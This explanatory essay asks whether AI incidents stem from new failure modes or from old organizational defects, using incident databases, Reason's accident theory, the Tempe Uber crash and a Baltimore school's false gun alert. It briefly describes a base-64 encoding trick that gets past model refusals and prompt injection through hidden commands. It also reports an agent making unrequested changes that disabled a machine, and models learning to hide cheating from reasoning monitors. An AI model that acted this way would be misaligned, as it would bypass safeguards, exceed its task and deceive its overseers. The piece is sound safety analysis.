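# Which AI failures are new, and which are old organizational defects that AI exposed

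## What AI incident databases record

When an AI system plays a part in harm, the cause may be the way AI models behave, a weakness the organization already had, or both, and it is often hard to tell which. A natural place to start looking is the public lists of AI incidents that several groups keep. These lists record events in which an AI system is implicated in harm or, on some lists, near harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the range with three entries from one list: an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a financial "flash crash", and a facial recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest.

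### Three databases and their sources

The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates from 2020 and is maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news article or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes a qualifying event. Each source document is recorded as a report and each event as an incident, so one incident may have dozens of reports. Krawczyk and colleagues put the total in March 2026 at 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents. Much of the initial collection came from a research assistant who searched Google for key words from existing lists of AI failures and opened promising links on the first three pages of results. The database's history page accordingly describes the collection as representative of "public incidents", the ones that reached the popular or research press.

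The second list is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor. It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and compiled mostly by software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. One language model removes events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. A third model then writes the title, summary and other fields from three of the articles. The OECD gives the daily total as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. It plans to add public submissions and court rulings.

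The monitor's timing makes causes harder to study. It attaches new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD expects that later ones will often be filed as separate events. Four days is enough to learn that something went wrong, but the reasons tend to come out later, in an investigation, a lawsuit or a company's own post-mortem.

The third list is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became a public resource independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is broader than the other two lists because it includes ordinary algorithms and automation, and controversies as well as harms. Anyone can submit a case. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*,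 AIAAIC particularly asks for cases where the opacity of a system "and/or its governance" seems to have contributed to the problem, so it expects some of the causes to be organizational.

The counts are going up quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent, after yearly figures that stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor reached a peak of 435 incidents in the single month of January 2026. (Editors go on adding incidents to past years, so older totals shift.)

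It is hard to say how much of this growth reflects more harm, because counts rise when more organizations use AI, when reporters take more interest, and when editors get through more submissions. A survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey points to a slower change. The share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, though the affected organizations reported more incidents each. Half of them reported three to five in 2025, up from 30 percent the year before. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn researchers not to treat counts as safety rates unless they also know how much each system is used.

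### What counts as an incident

The AIID includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The OECD includes events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

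The databases differ most clearly in how they treat near harm. The OECD files potential harm separately, as a "hazard". AIAAIC includes it (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The AIID includes near harm too, but only when something outside the system averted the damage. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked.

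Neither definition requires the AI system to be at fault. Atherton and McGregor consider a system implicated when it played an important role in the chain of events, though it "need not be the sole or dominant cause". Editors ask whether this specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system. Several causes of the same event can meet this but-for test. An arrest might not have happened without a bad face match, but it also might not have happened if a detective had checked the suspect's alibi. The guide also defines an AI system broadly enough to cover human operators and organizational workflows, and it tells editors to include harm that is "institutionally produced".

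The OECD's wording also covers organizational failures, because it includes harm that AI causes "indirectly" or through its "use". If a hospital harms patients by applying a sound model to people it was never meant for, the harm comes from use, and the failure is the hospital's.

The AIID covers only events that an AI system helped to cause. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company that runs an AI program and leaks its employees' data through ordinary access controls. The leak is outside the database's scope because no AI system contributed to it. This rule is sensible for a database of AI incidents, but it means the AIID has no comparison group and can't be used to find out how often lax access controls harm people without any AI. A very old defect can therefore look new when it is first filed under AI. The guide also presumptively excludes model errors that stay inside testing,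 so the database is missing much of the strange model behaviour that developers catch in time.

### How the entries are sorted

*Why We Need to Know More*, published in 2022, compares the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC for the basic fields of date, location, sector and responsible parties. The AIID also hosts three classification schemes from outside groups and its own researchers, and its *List of taxonomies* gives their main fields.

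The first scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, CSET requires (1) an entity that experienced (2) a harm event or harm issue that annotators can (3) directly link to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. The requirement of a direct link makes this definition stricter than the database's own rule, and many entries fail it. Of 82 annotated incidents in information and communication, 59 qualify. Two annotators classify each incident independently and record details such as the sector, the basis of any discrimination and the system's autonomy. The autonomy field comes nearest to describing an organization's precautions, since it separates systems that ran with no human oversight, systems that a person was watching and could override, and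 systems that only made suggestions. But it describes the arrangement only on the day of the incident. AIAAIC's classification also sorts by harm. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) developed it with AIAAIC's Charlie Pownall in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*.

Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the scheme that covers the causes of incidents. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) have annotators start with the system's goal, which press reports nearly always reveal. Annotators infer the likely technology from that goal and from earlier incidents that share it, then use the technology to infer the likely technical failure, such as a skewed training set. They mark each label "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51 percent of the labels were "potential",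 and the average incident had 3.78 technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor attribute this to the fact that outsiders seldom know exactly what caused an AI incident. They also say that they classified incidents from the perspective of machine learning engineers and left governance and human factors for later. The three GMF fields that the AI Incident Database now lists are still goal, technology and technical failure.

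The third scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks compiled from other taxonomies. It classifies risks by type and, separately, by cause. For the causal classification, the repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines "entity" as whether an AI or a human made the decision or took the action, "intent" as whether the outcome was expected, and "timing" as whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

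The "Timing" field in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* refers to stages in the life of the AI system. A coding error in the model counts as pre-deployment, but the field has no category for a customer database that was already full of errors ten years before anyone bought the model. So although the tracker tags only 2 percent of incidents as pre-deployment, this figure does not show how many grew out of old organizational defects.

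Coverage is patchy. Krawczyk and colleagues find that most AIID reports carry only the basic fields, and Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the hosted schemes to the full database. The MIT AI Risk Repository, however, reports that Arcola AI's language-model pipeline has labelled every AIID incident under the MIT schemes. Sidhu and colleagues are probably describing what the AIID itself publishes, while MIT is describing its own separate tracker.

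None of the three schemes has a field for whether the defect was there before the AI, so better coverage would not fill the gap. Pittaras and McGregor use incident 72 in the database as their worked example. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's automatic translation turned the Arabic caption on his photograph, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. Press reports at the time said that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post first. Under GMF the goal is translation and the failure is some weakness in the translation model. CSET's fields would add the sector and the harm to the man, and MIT's would presumably classify the incident as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment. None of these fields would show whether officers had acted on bad translations before, including any by humans, or whether the force had ever required a second reader.

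An editor can mention such things in the free-text description, which is usually about 500 characters long, but nobody can count them there. The editor also usually lacks the evidence that would settle the matter, which Sidhu and colleagues call organizational context: documented safeguards, oversight structures, and the approval path for a change. Organizations hold those records internally, and few press reports include them.

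### Active failures and latent conditions

Accident investigators in other industries have long had terms for what is missing. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied disasters in shipping, nuclear power and other industries, distinguished active failures from latent conditions, an idea he set out in *Human Error* (1990) and later refined. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the work, such as a pilot or a nurse, and its effects show almost at once. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or the writers of procedures have left in the system. It can remain harmless for years, until it combines with an active failure or some local accident.

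One of Reason's cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. The active failure was that the crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. But the captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light for them, although captains in the fleet had asked for one. Company practice let him assume that the doors were shut unless someone told him otherwise. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983, also because a crewman was asleep. Dismissing the crewman on the *Herald* would have left the company practice and the lack of an indicator light unchanged, so the same accident could have happened again.

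Now suppose that an AI system, in place of the crewman, commits the active failure. Three terms cover the possibilities.

A *pre-existing defect* is a weakness in an organization's data, ownership, procedures or controls that existed before the AI system was installed. A control is any rule or mechanism, such as a permission limit, a second reviewer or a backup, that prevents, limits or detects a harmful action. The term is narrower than Reason's *latent condition*, which would also include a mistake the organization made when installing the AI, such as giving it far too many permissions.

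A *new failure mode* is a type of failure that depends on how AI models are trained or how they process input, and has no close counterpart in people or ordinary software. One candidate is prompt injection, in which a model reads a document for its user and follows an instruction that someone else has hidden in the text. An error such as a mistranslation does not qualify by itself, because human translators also make mistakes.

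A *joint failure* is an incident that would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, if either the AI's behaviour or a pre-existing defect had been absent. The arrest over "good morning" looks like one. The police would have had no reason to act on a correct translation, and an officer who read Arabic would probably have stopped the arrest if they had checked the translation. But it was a joint failure only if the police lacked that check before they began to rely on the software.

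## How to tell a new kind of failure from an old defect

Whether the Israeli police had a second reader before they started using machine translation is a question of fact, even if nobody outside the force can answer it. Whether the mistranslation was a *new* kind of failure is harder to decide, because people use "new" in three senses.

### Three senses of "new"

A failure can have a new mechanism. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that some AI systems refuse a malicious request in plain English but comply when the same request is written in base-64, a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits. A bank clerk who refuses to help with a fraud would not agree to it because the request arrived in code. Attackers have long slipped encoded text past ordinary software filters, which is a partial precedent, but those filters could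 not read the text. The AI system can read the request well enough to carry it out and still does not refuse it.

An old mechanism can also turn up in a new place, such as a self-driving car. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop watching it, and they watch less carefully the more reliable it is. Researchers call this automation complacency. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites earlier evidence of automation complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

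Sometimes only the rate or scale of a failure is new. Clerks have always deleted the wrong file now and then. A program that processes a year's worth of a clerk's files overnight can do a year's worth of damage in that time, even if its error rate per file is no higher.

A failure mode is new in the strict sense only if its mechanism is new. Nobody has an established control for such a failure, so addressing it usually requires work on the model itself or some way to contain the model. When an old mechanism appears in a new place, people in another industry have often already worked out controls that the organization can carry over. When a known failure happens at a higher rate, the organization may only need to tighten a control it already has, such as a cap on deletions per hour. Microsoft's security researchers label the failures of AI agents "novel" or "existing", which does not distinguish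 between the last two cases.

### The substitution test

Aviation safety specialists developed this test as part of an approach called just culture, to decide when to blame a person. Under SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* for European aviation, organizations do not punish front-line staff for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Someone then has to decide which actions belong in each category.

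Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, credits the substitution test to Neil Johnston, who described it in the magazine *Flight Deck* in 1995. The investigator imagines replacing the person involved with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the replacement would have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", Johnston wrote, "apportioning blame has no material role to play". Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

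Reason made the substitution test one step in a decision tree. The investigator first asks whether the person intended both the act and its consequences, which would suggest sabotage. The next questions are whether drugs or alcohol played a part and whether the person knowingly broke a safety procedure, and the substitution test follows. Vietnam Airlines uses a similar tree, in which the test is the fourth of five stages. Reason thought perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts would turn out to be blameless.

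To find the weakness behind an AI incident, rather than to assign blame, the investigator asks whether the same harm would have happened about as often if a person or an ordinary script had had the same access and information as the AI system. If so, the weakness probably lies in the access or the information, and a better model would not help much.

The investigator therefore needs to know what instructions and permissions the system had at the time, and what material it read. The investigator also needs a base rate for how often people go wrong in the same job. Few organizations have one, because they record the sessions that end in trouble and do not count the others.

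Without a base rate, the test tends to become whether a person could have made the same mistake. That is true of nearly any deletion, misreading or wrong payment, so it shows very little. If a person makes a mistake once in a thousand attempts and a system makes it once in a hundred, the system's additional mistakes may account for most of the harm.

A person can also fail the substitution test because of an organizational defect. In one of Reason's cases, a technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. He fails the test because a properly trained technician would have wired the box differently. But he was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without adequate training or supervision, and the official inquiry found that the underlying problems were in the system. Similarly, an AI system may do something that no competent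 employee would do, and the organization may still have been wrong to give it the job unsupervised.

### The repair test

An investigator can ask which single change, to the model or to the organization, would have prevented the harm and would also prevent its recurrence. This avoids guessing what a hypothetical employee would have done. The change must meet both conditions. If an agent obeys a malicious instruction on a web page, blocking that page prevents an exact repeat, but it doesn't prevent the same attack from another page.

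Engineers get the best evidence by making the change and running the same inputs through the system again, or by simulating the event with the change in place. This can be difficult with an AI model. According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators may need the exact version of the model, the surrounding code, settings such as the random seed, and a level of access that developers seldom give outsiders.

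A repair can prevent a harm without fixing its cause. At the time of the Tempe crash, the landscaped median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. If the rocks had been there in March 2018, the pedestrian might have crossed somewhere else and lived, but it would be strange to call the bricks the cause of her death. Every harm depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them counts as a repair. The test therefore works better for comparing repairs than for finding a cause, and even then someone has to check what else each repair would do. For example, a car that brakes hard at every doubtful object will hit fewer pedestrians, but other cars will hit it from behind.

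### The history test

Reason's decision tree ends with a question about the person's record. One can similarly ask whether an organization had the same defect before the AI system arrived, and whether that defect had already caused harm or near harm.

Old incident tickets, audit findings and near-miss reports can show whether a failure also happened before the AI was introduced, if anyone kept them. Aviation is unusually good at keeping such records. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which offers pilots limited protection from penalties if they report their own mistakes, received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. Sidhu and colleagues note that no widely adopted system collects near misses for AI incidents. The history test also needs records from before the AI, which an ordinary business had even less reason to collect.

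A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a failure is new. Perhaps nobody wrote down the near misses, or the defect was there but nothing had set it off. A login that can delete a whole database is dangerous even if careful staff have never used it that way in ten years. A bad record shows that the defect is old, but the defect may have had little to do with the latest incident.

### An invented example of joint causation

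Suppose that a company (this example and all its numbers are invented) runs 10,000 maintenance sessions on its database. The login for these sessions is over-powerful, since it can delete customer records as well as read them. People misuse it by mistake once in 1,000 sessions, and an AI agent does so once in 100. The company could add a confirmation step, in which a second person approves each deletion, and this would stop 95 percent of the mistaken ones. The expected numbers of wrongful deletions are:

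| Who does the work | With the confirmation step | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 10 |
| AI agent | 5 | 100 |

With people doing the work and the confirmation step in place, the baseline is 0.5 deletions. Replacing the people with the agent but keeping the step raises it to 5, an increase of 4.5. Removing the step but keeping the people raises it to 10, an increase of 9.5. Making both changes raises it to 100, an increase of 99.5. The separate increases add up to only 14, so the other 85.5 deletions come from combining the two changes. Their effects multiply because the agent makes ten times as many mistakes and, without the step, twenty times as many mistakes get through.

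A manager who wants to know "how much of this was the AI" has to divide up that 85.5 somehow. One well-known method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to share out the gains of a group among its members. It takes every order in which the factors could have arrived, works out what each one adds when it arrives, and averages the results. With two factors there are two orders:

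- If the agent comes first, it adds 4.5 and the missing step then adds 95.
- If the missing step comes first, it adds 9.5 and the agent then adds 90.

The averages are 47.25 for the agent and 52.25 for the missing step. Each equals that factor's separate effect plus half of the 85.5.

The equal split behind these figures is a convention. If the company had gone without the step for years and brought in the agent last spring, someone could reasonably attribute everything that changed to the more recent addition, which assigns the agent 90. Someone who thinks no company should run a database without a confirmation step could attribute 95 to the missing step and 4.5 to the agent. Dividing the total in proportion to the separate effects gives the agent about 32. All of these splits use the same table and add up to 99.5. Counting more deletions could not show which is right, because the choice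 depends on a view about responsibility.

The choice of repair does not depend on the split. Of 100 deletions, the confirmation step alone would prevent 95, and an agent as careful as a person would alone prevent 90. Most of these are the same deletions, so once the company has the step, the better agent prevents only another 4.5. If the step is also cheaper, it should come first.

The example also shows how the tests work. It is true here that a person could have done it, but saying so hides a tenfold difference. The history test might find something, since a company that ran 1,000 sessions a year with people would have expected about one wrongful deletion a year before it adopted the agent. The repair test gives two good answers. These results assume that the step works equally well for people and for the agent. If reviewers get used to approving whatever the agent proposes and stop only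 half of its mistakes, 50 deletions remain.

### Records for incidents with AI agents

Real investigators hardly ever have a table like that. They have one incident and whatever records survive. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for incidents with AI agents that links possible causes to the records that would confirm them. They sort the causes into three classes:

| Class of factor | What it covers | Records that bear mainly on it |
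|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information available to the agent | User prompts, web pages and other outside material, details of each tool and its permissions, errors and state |
| Cognitive | Errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action | None of its own |

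The system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and scaffolding is the ordinary code that connects the model to its user and tools. Three kinds of record are relevant to all the classes and are almost the only evidence for investigating cognitive errors: the model's reasoning traces (the working it writes out before it acts), its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps.

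"Cognitive" here refers to visible flaws in what an agent does, and Ezell and colleagues say they do not assume a humanlike mind. Their example is an agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), miss that subscribers pay repeatedly (understanding), build its own card-number form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and system and contextual factors contribute to them.

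One of the incidents they mention shows how the classes combine. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent that could run commands on his computer to connect to another machine on his network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent made changes he had not intended to that machine and left it unusable. The unrestricted access would be a contextual factor, and the unrequested changes would be a decision-making error. The command log would be enough to establish both, but explaining why the model was inclined to go beyond its task would require knowledge of its training, which only the developer has.

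The records used to diagnose a failure can be misleading or incomplete. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, and developers who penalize a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Logs may also be unavailable. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Public accounts give even less detail. For one flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to recognize a hidden command as malicious or had recognized it and complied anyway.

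The framework also covers little about organizations. It draws on methods such as aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: organizational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the acts themselves. Ezell and colleagues include a class for the developer's choices but none for supervision by the company that uses the agent. They count excessive access as a contextual factor but have no category for who granted it, whether anyone reviewed it, or how long it had been in place. An investigator would have to add those questions to use the framework for the history test.

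### The Tempe investigation

The Tempe crash is a good case for trying the three tests because the NTSB had evidence that outsiders usually lack, including second-by-second data from the car, video of the operator, and the company's records.

The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. On the night of March 18, 2018, it was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when a woman crossed the road ahead, pushing a bicycle, at a point with no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. So although she was walking steadily towards the car's path, the system kept treating her as standing still or moving along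 the next lane.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, and then to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. By then, hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

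The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also listed three contributing weaknesses at Uber, all of which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors it named were the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. The perception faults are not in the probable cause statement, but the NTSB's findings include them as a limitation that any developer should expect in an unfinished system and that Uber should have managed.

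If an attentive person had been driving instead of the software, the NTSB calculated, they would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, a simpler product, would also have done well. Uber had switched it off during tests because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank commands from both. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

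The behaviour of Uber's system made a difference, but most of the mechanism was not new. The flickering between categories looks like a weakness of machine perception. But discarding the tracking history, making no allowance for jaywalkers and delaying the brakes were bad design decisions of the kind also found in ordinary software.

The answer changes if the substitute replaces the operator, which is closer to Johnston's original test. The fair comparison is with another trained operator, alone at night on a familiar route, watching a system that seldom needed help. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, even though its supervisors rarely checked the videos. This suggests that Uber could not have solved the problem just by hiring someone else, though it does not excuse this operator, who broke a clear rule.

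The repair test identifies several possible repairs for the Uber crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Leaving Volvo's braking on would probably have prevented the crash too. A second operator might also have prevented it, but Uber had removed second operators about five months earlier so that it could run more cars. Another possible repair is a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, which Uber installed after the crash. The new software corrects the faults that led to this death. An independent braking system or an alert operator also gives some protection against undiscovered faults, so those repairs do more to prevent future crashes.

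The history test is hard to apply to the Tempe crash because Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop automated vehicles, so the group had never operated without AI. Its weaknesses were older than the crash. Uber was even using motorized dummies to train its operators for jaywalkers while its software made no allowance for them. But these weaknesses arose with the AI programme, so they were latent conditions in Reason's wide sense, not pre-existing defects. Tempe was largely an organizational failure but not an old one, so it fits neither category if incidents are sorted into "AI failures" and "old defects".

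### The objection from system safety

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to look for separable causes. Their field, system safety, developed around complex engineering such as aircraft and nuclear plants. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, who defines system safety as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them. By "hazard" she means a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough.

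*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, including that a chain of events cannot adequately describe an accident. Investigators who look for a root cause tend to settle on a technical fault or an operator's error and overlook the conditions that produced it. Leveson would have them ask which constraints should have kept the system safe, and who should have enforced them. Even then, an old defect and a new failure sometimes cannot be separated. In Dobbe's example of predictive policing, biased policing leads to more arrests in some neighbourhoods, those arrests become training data, and the model's predictions then send more officers to the same places. After a few rounds, nobody can tell how much of the bias comes from the model.

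*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that accidents can happen when no component has failed. It cites a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States and used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The harm came from the choice of what to predict, not from a malfunction. The paper also rejects the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, associated with Reason, for treating failures as random. The Tempe crash supports this objection, since the NTSB traced three weaknesses at Uber to the same safety culture.

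The invented database example supports much of this objection, because 85.5 of the 99.5 extra deletions have no separate owner. But Kroll and colleagues go too far if, by calling AI systems "not so novel," they mean that new mechanisms hardly matter. A study of a company's management might show that the company needed a way to contain a misbehaving model, but it would not have shown that encoding a request in base-64 gets past a refusal.

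A company still has to divide its budget among a better model, confirmation steps and people to read the logs, and resolving to improve "the whole system" doesn't settle how much to spend on each. It can decide without separable causes if it can estimate what each repair would prevent, given the repairs it already has. Leveson's constraints need the same estimate, since each one costs money. The NTSB, whose analysis of Tempe comes close to system safety, addressed six recommendations to four bodies: the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators, and Uber. All six concern safety assessment, oversight or management. None was for a better pedestrian detector, though Uber had already changed its software by then.

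## The false gun alert at a Baltimore County school

Staff at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, corrected the software's false gun alert within two minutes, whereas nobody corrected the software's mistake in time in the Tempe crash. Armed police came to the school anyway. The underlying weakness was unclear ownership. Ownership is unclear when an organization has not settled who makes a decision, or when it has but other people can act as if the decision had never been made.

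### Nineteen minutes in October 2025

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, sells software that searches frames from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. In 2023, Baltimore County's school district announced that it would connect about 7,000 cameras to the software. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) described this as the largest deployment of its kind in the United States.

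People are supposed to check each alert twice before anyone calls the police. Omnilert's monitoring staff first look at the image and decide whether to forward it. The district's Department of School Safety then either validates the alert and notifies the police, or cancels it. Nobody is supposed to act further on a cancelled alert. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

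On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside the school with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Omnilert sent an alert at 7:04. By 7:06 three people had reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager, and a county police official who works with the schools. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the Doritos bag.

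### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained that the system was ineffective or that it targeted students of colour. The office reported its findings in November 2025, and The Baltimore Banner quotes them at length.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

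The safety office had formal authority over the decision and could close the alert in Omnilert's system, but it could not stop a principal from starting a police response by another route. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that investigators found weaknesses in the school's procedures that let staff pass cancelled alerts to police as possible live threats. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* describes this as a failure in the school's delegation-of-authority process, meaning its arrangements for who may decide what on whose behalf.

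The same page says the principal apparently never had training on the tool. The passages in the Banner are less definite. Investigators heard that principals and other administrators had in-person training before the district switched the system on, but they received no attendance logs and could not verify that the training took place. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

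The police department also had an ownership problem. One of its officials had helped cancel the alert, and ten of its staff were on the notification list, yet one of its precincts sent officers to the school 17 minutes after the cancellation. The department said the officers responded appropriately given the information they had. That may be true, but someone in their department already knew the alert had been canceled.

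The inspector general attributed the software's false alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The inspector general rejected the popular account that the software simply mistook a bag of chips for a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson put more weight on the lighting on the bag.

The office also concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software analyzes moving objects and does not consider race or gender. This reason is weak because a detector that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with dark skin. Comparing error rates would show whether it does. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities about white students, which no finding about the software could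 answer.

### What the students allege

On November 17, 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has yet tested the claims, and some go further than the inspector general's findings.

*Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, sets out the main allegations. Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert. The principal later sent the resource officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. Police then ordered all four students to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed them and searched them. The students say the police stopped them unlawfully, school officials lacked adequate procedures, and Omnilert was negligent. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*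 (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether such companies are liable for false alarms.

The district had a protocol, and its safety staff followed it. This conflicts with a literal reading of the complaint, which *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes as saying that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The inspector general's narrower criticism, that the protocol had gaps and that the district could not show it had taught the protocol to the people who needed it, is easier to defend.

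### Applying the three tests

Suppose a neighbour had phoned the principal at 7:04 to say that a boy outside the school seemed to have a gun. Safety staff check the cameras, see a snack, and text everyone to say so. The principal is studying the footage on her phone, misses the text and tells the resource officer, who calls the precinct. Nothing after the first minute depends on AI, so the substitution test points to the organization for what happened after the false alarm.

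The repair test gives a similar answer. A more accurate detector would have prevented this incident, but it would still raise some false alarms, and it wouldn't stop a neighbour from reporting a gun by mistake. A cancellation that nobody can miss would protect students from both kinds of false alarm. For example, the link in the original text message could open a page showing that the alert was cancelled, or a police dispatcher could check an alert's status before sending a car.

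Taking principals off the notification list would also have worked here, but safety staff may one day cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who disagrees could be the only check left. The Lawyers' Committee recommends requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This would allow a second opinion without letting one person act on an old screenshot.

The history test is less clear. Principals could presumably report a suspected gun to a resource officer long before 2023, and in any emergency service a correction can fail to reach the people acting on the first report. But the cancellation texts and the rule that principals receive alerts only for awareness came with Omnilert. Much of the weakness was therefore a latent condition that the district created when it installed the AI, as at Uber, and only part of it predated the system. There seems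 to be no public record of an earlier case in which county police acted on a gun report that the schools had already dismissed, though the press might not have heard about a visit that ended quietly.

### How much the detector contributed

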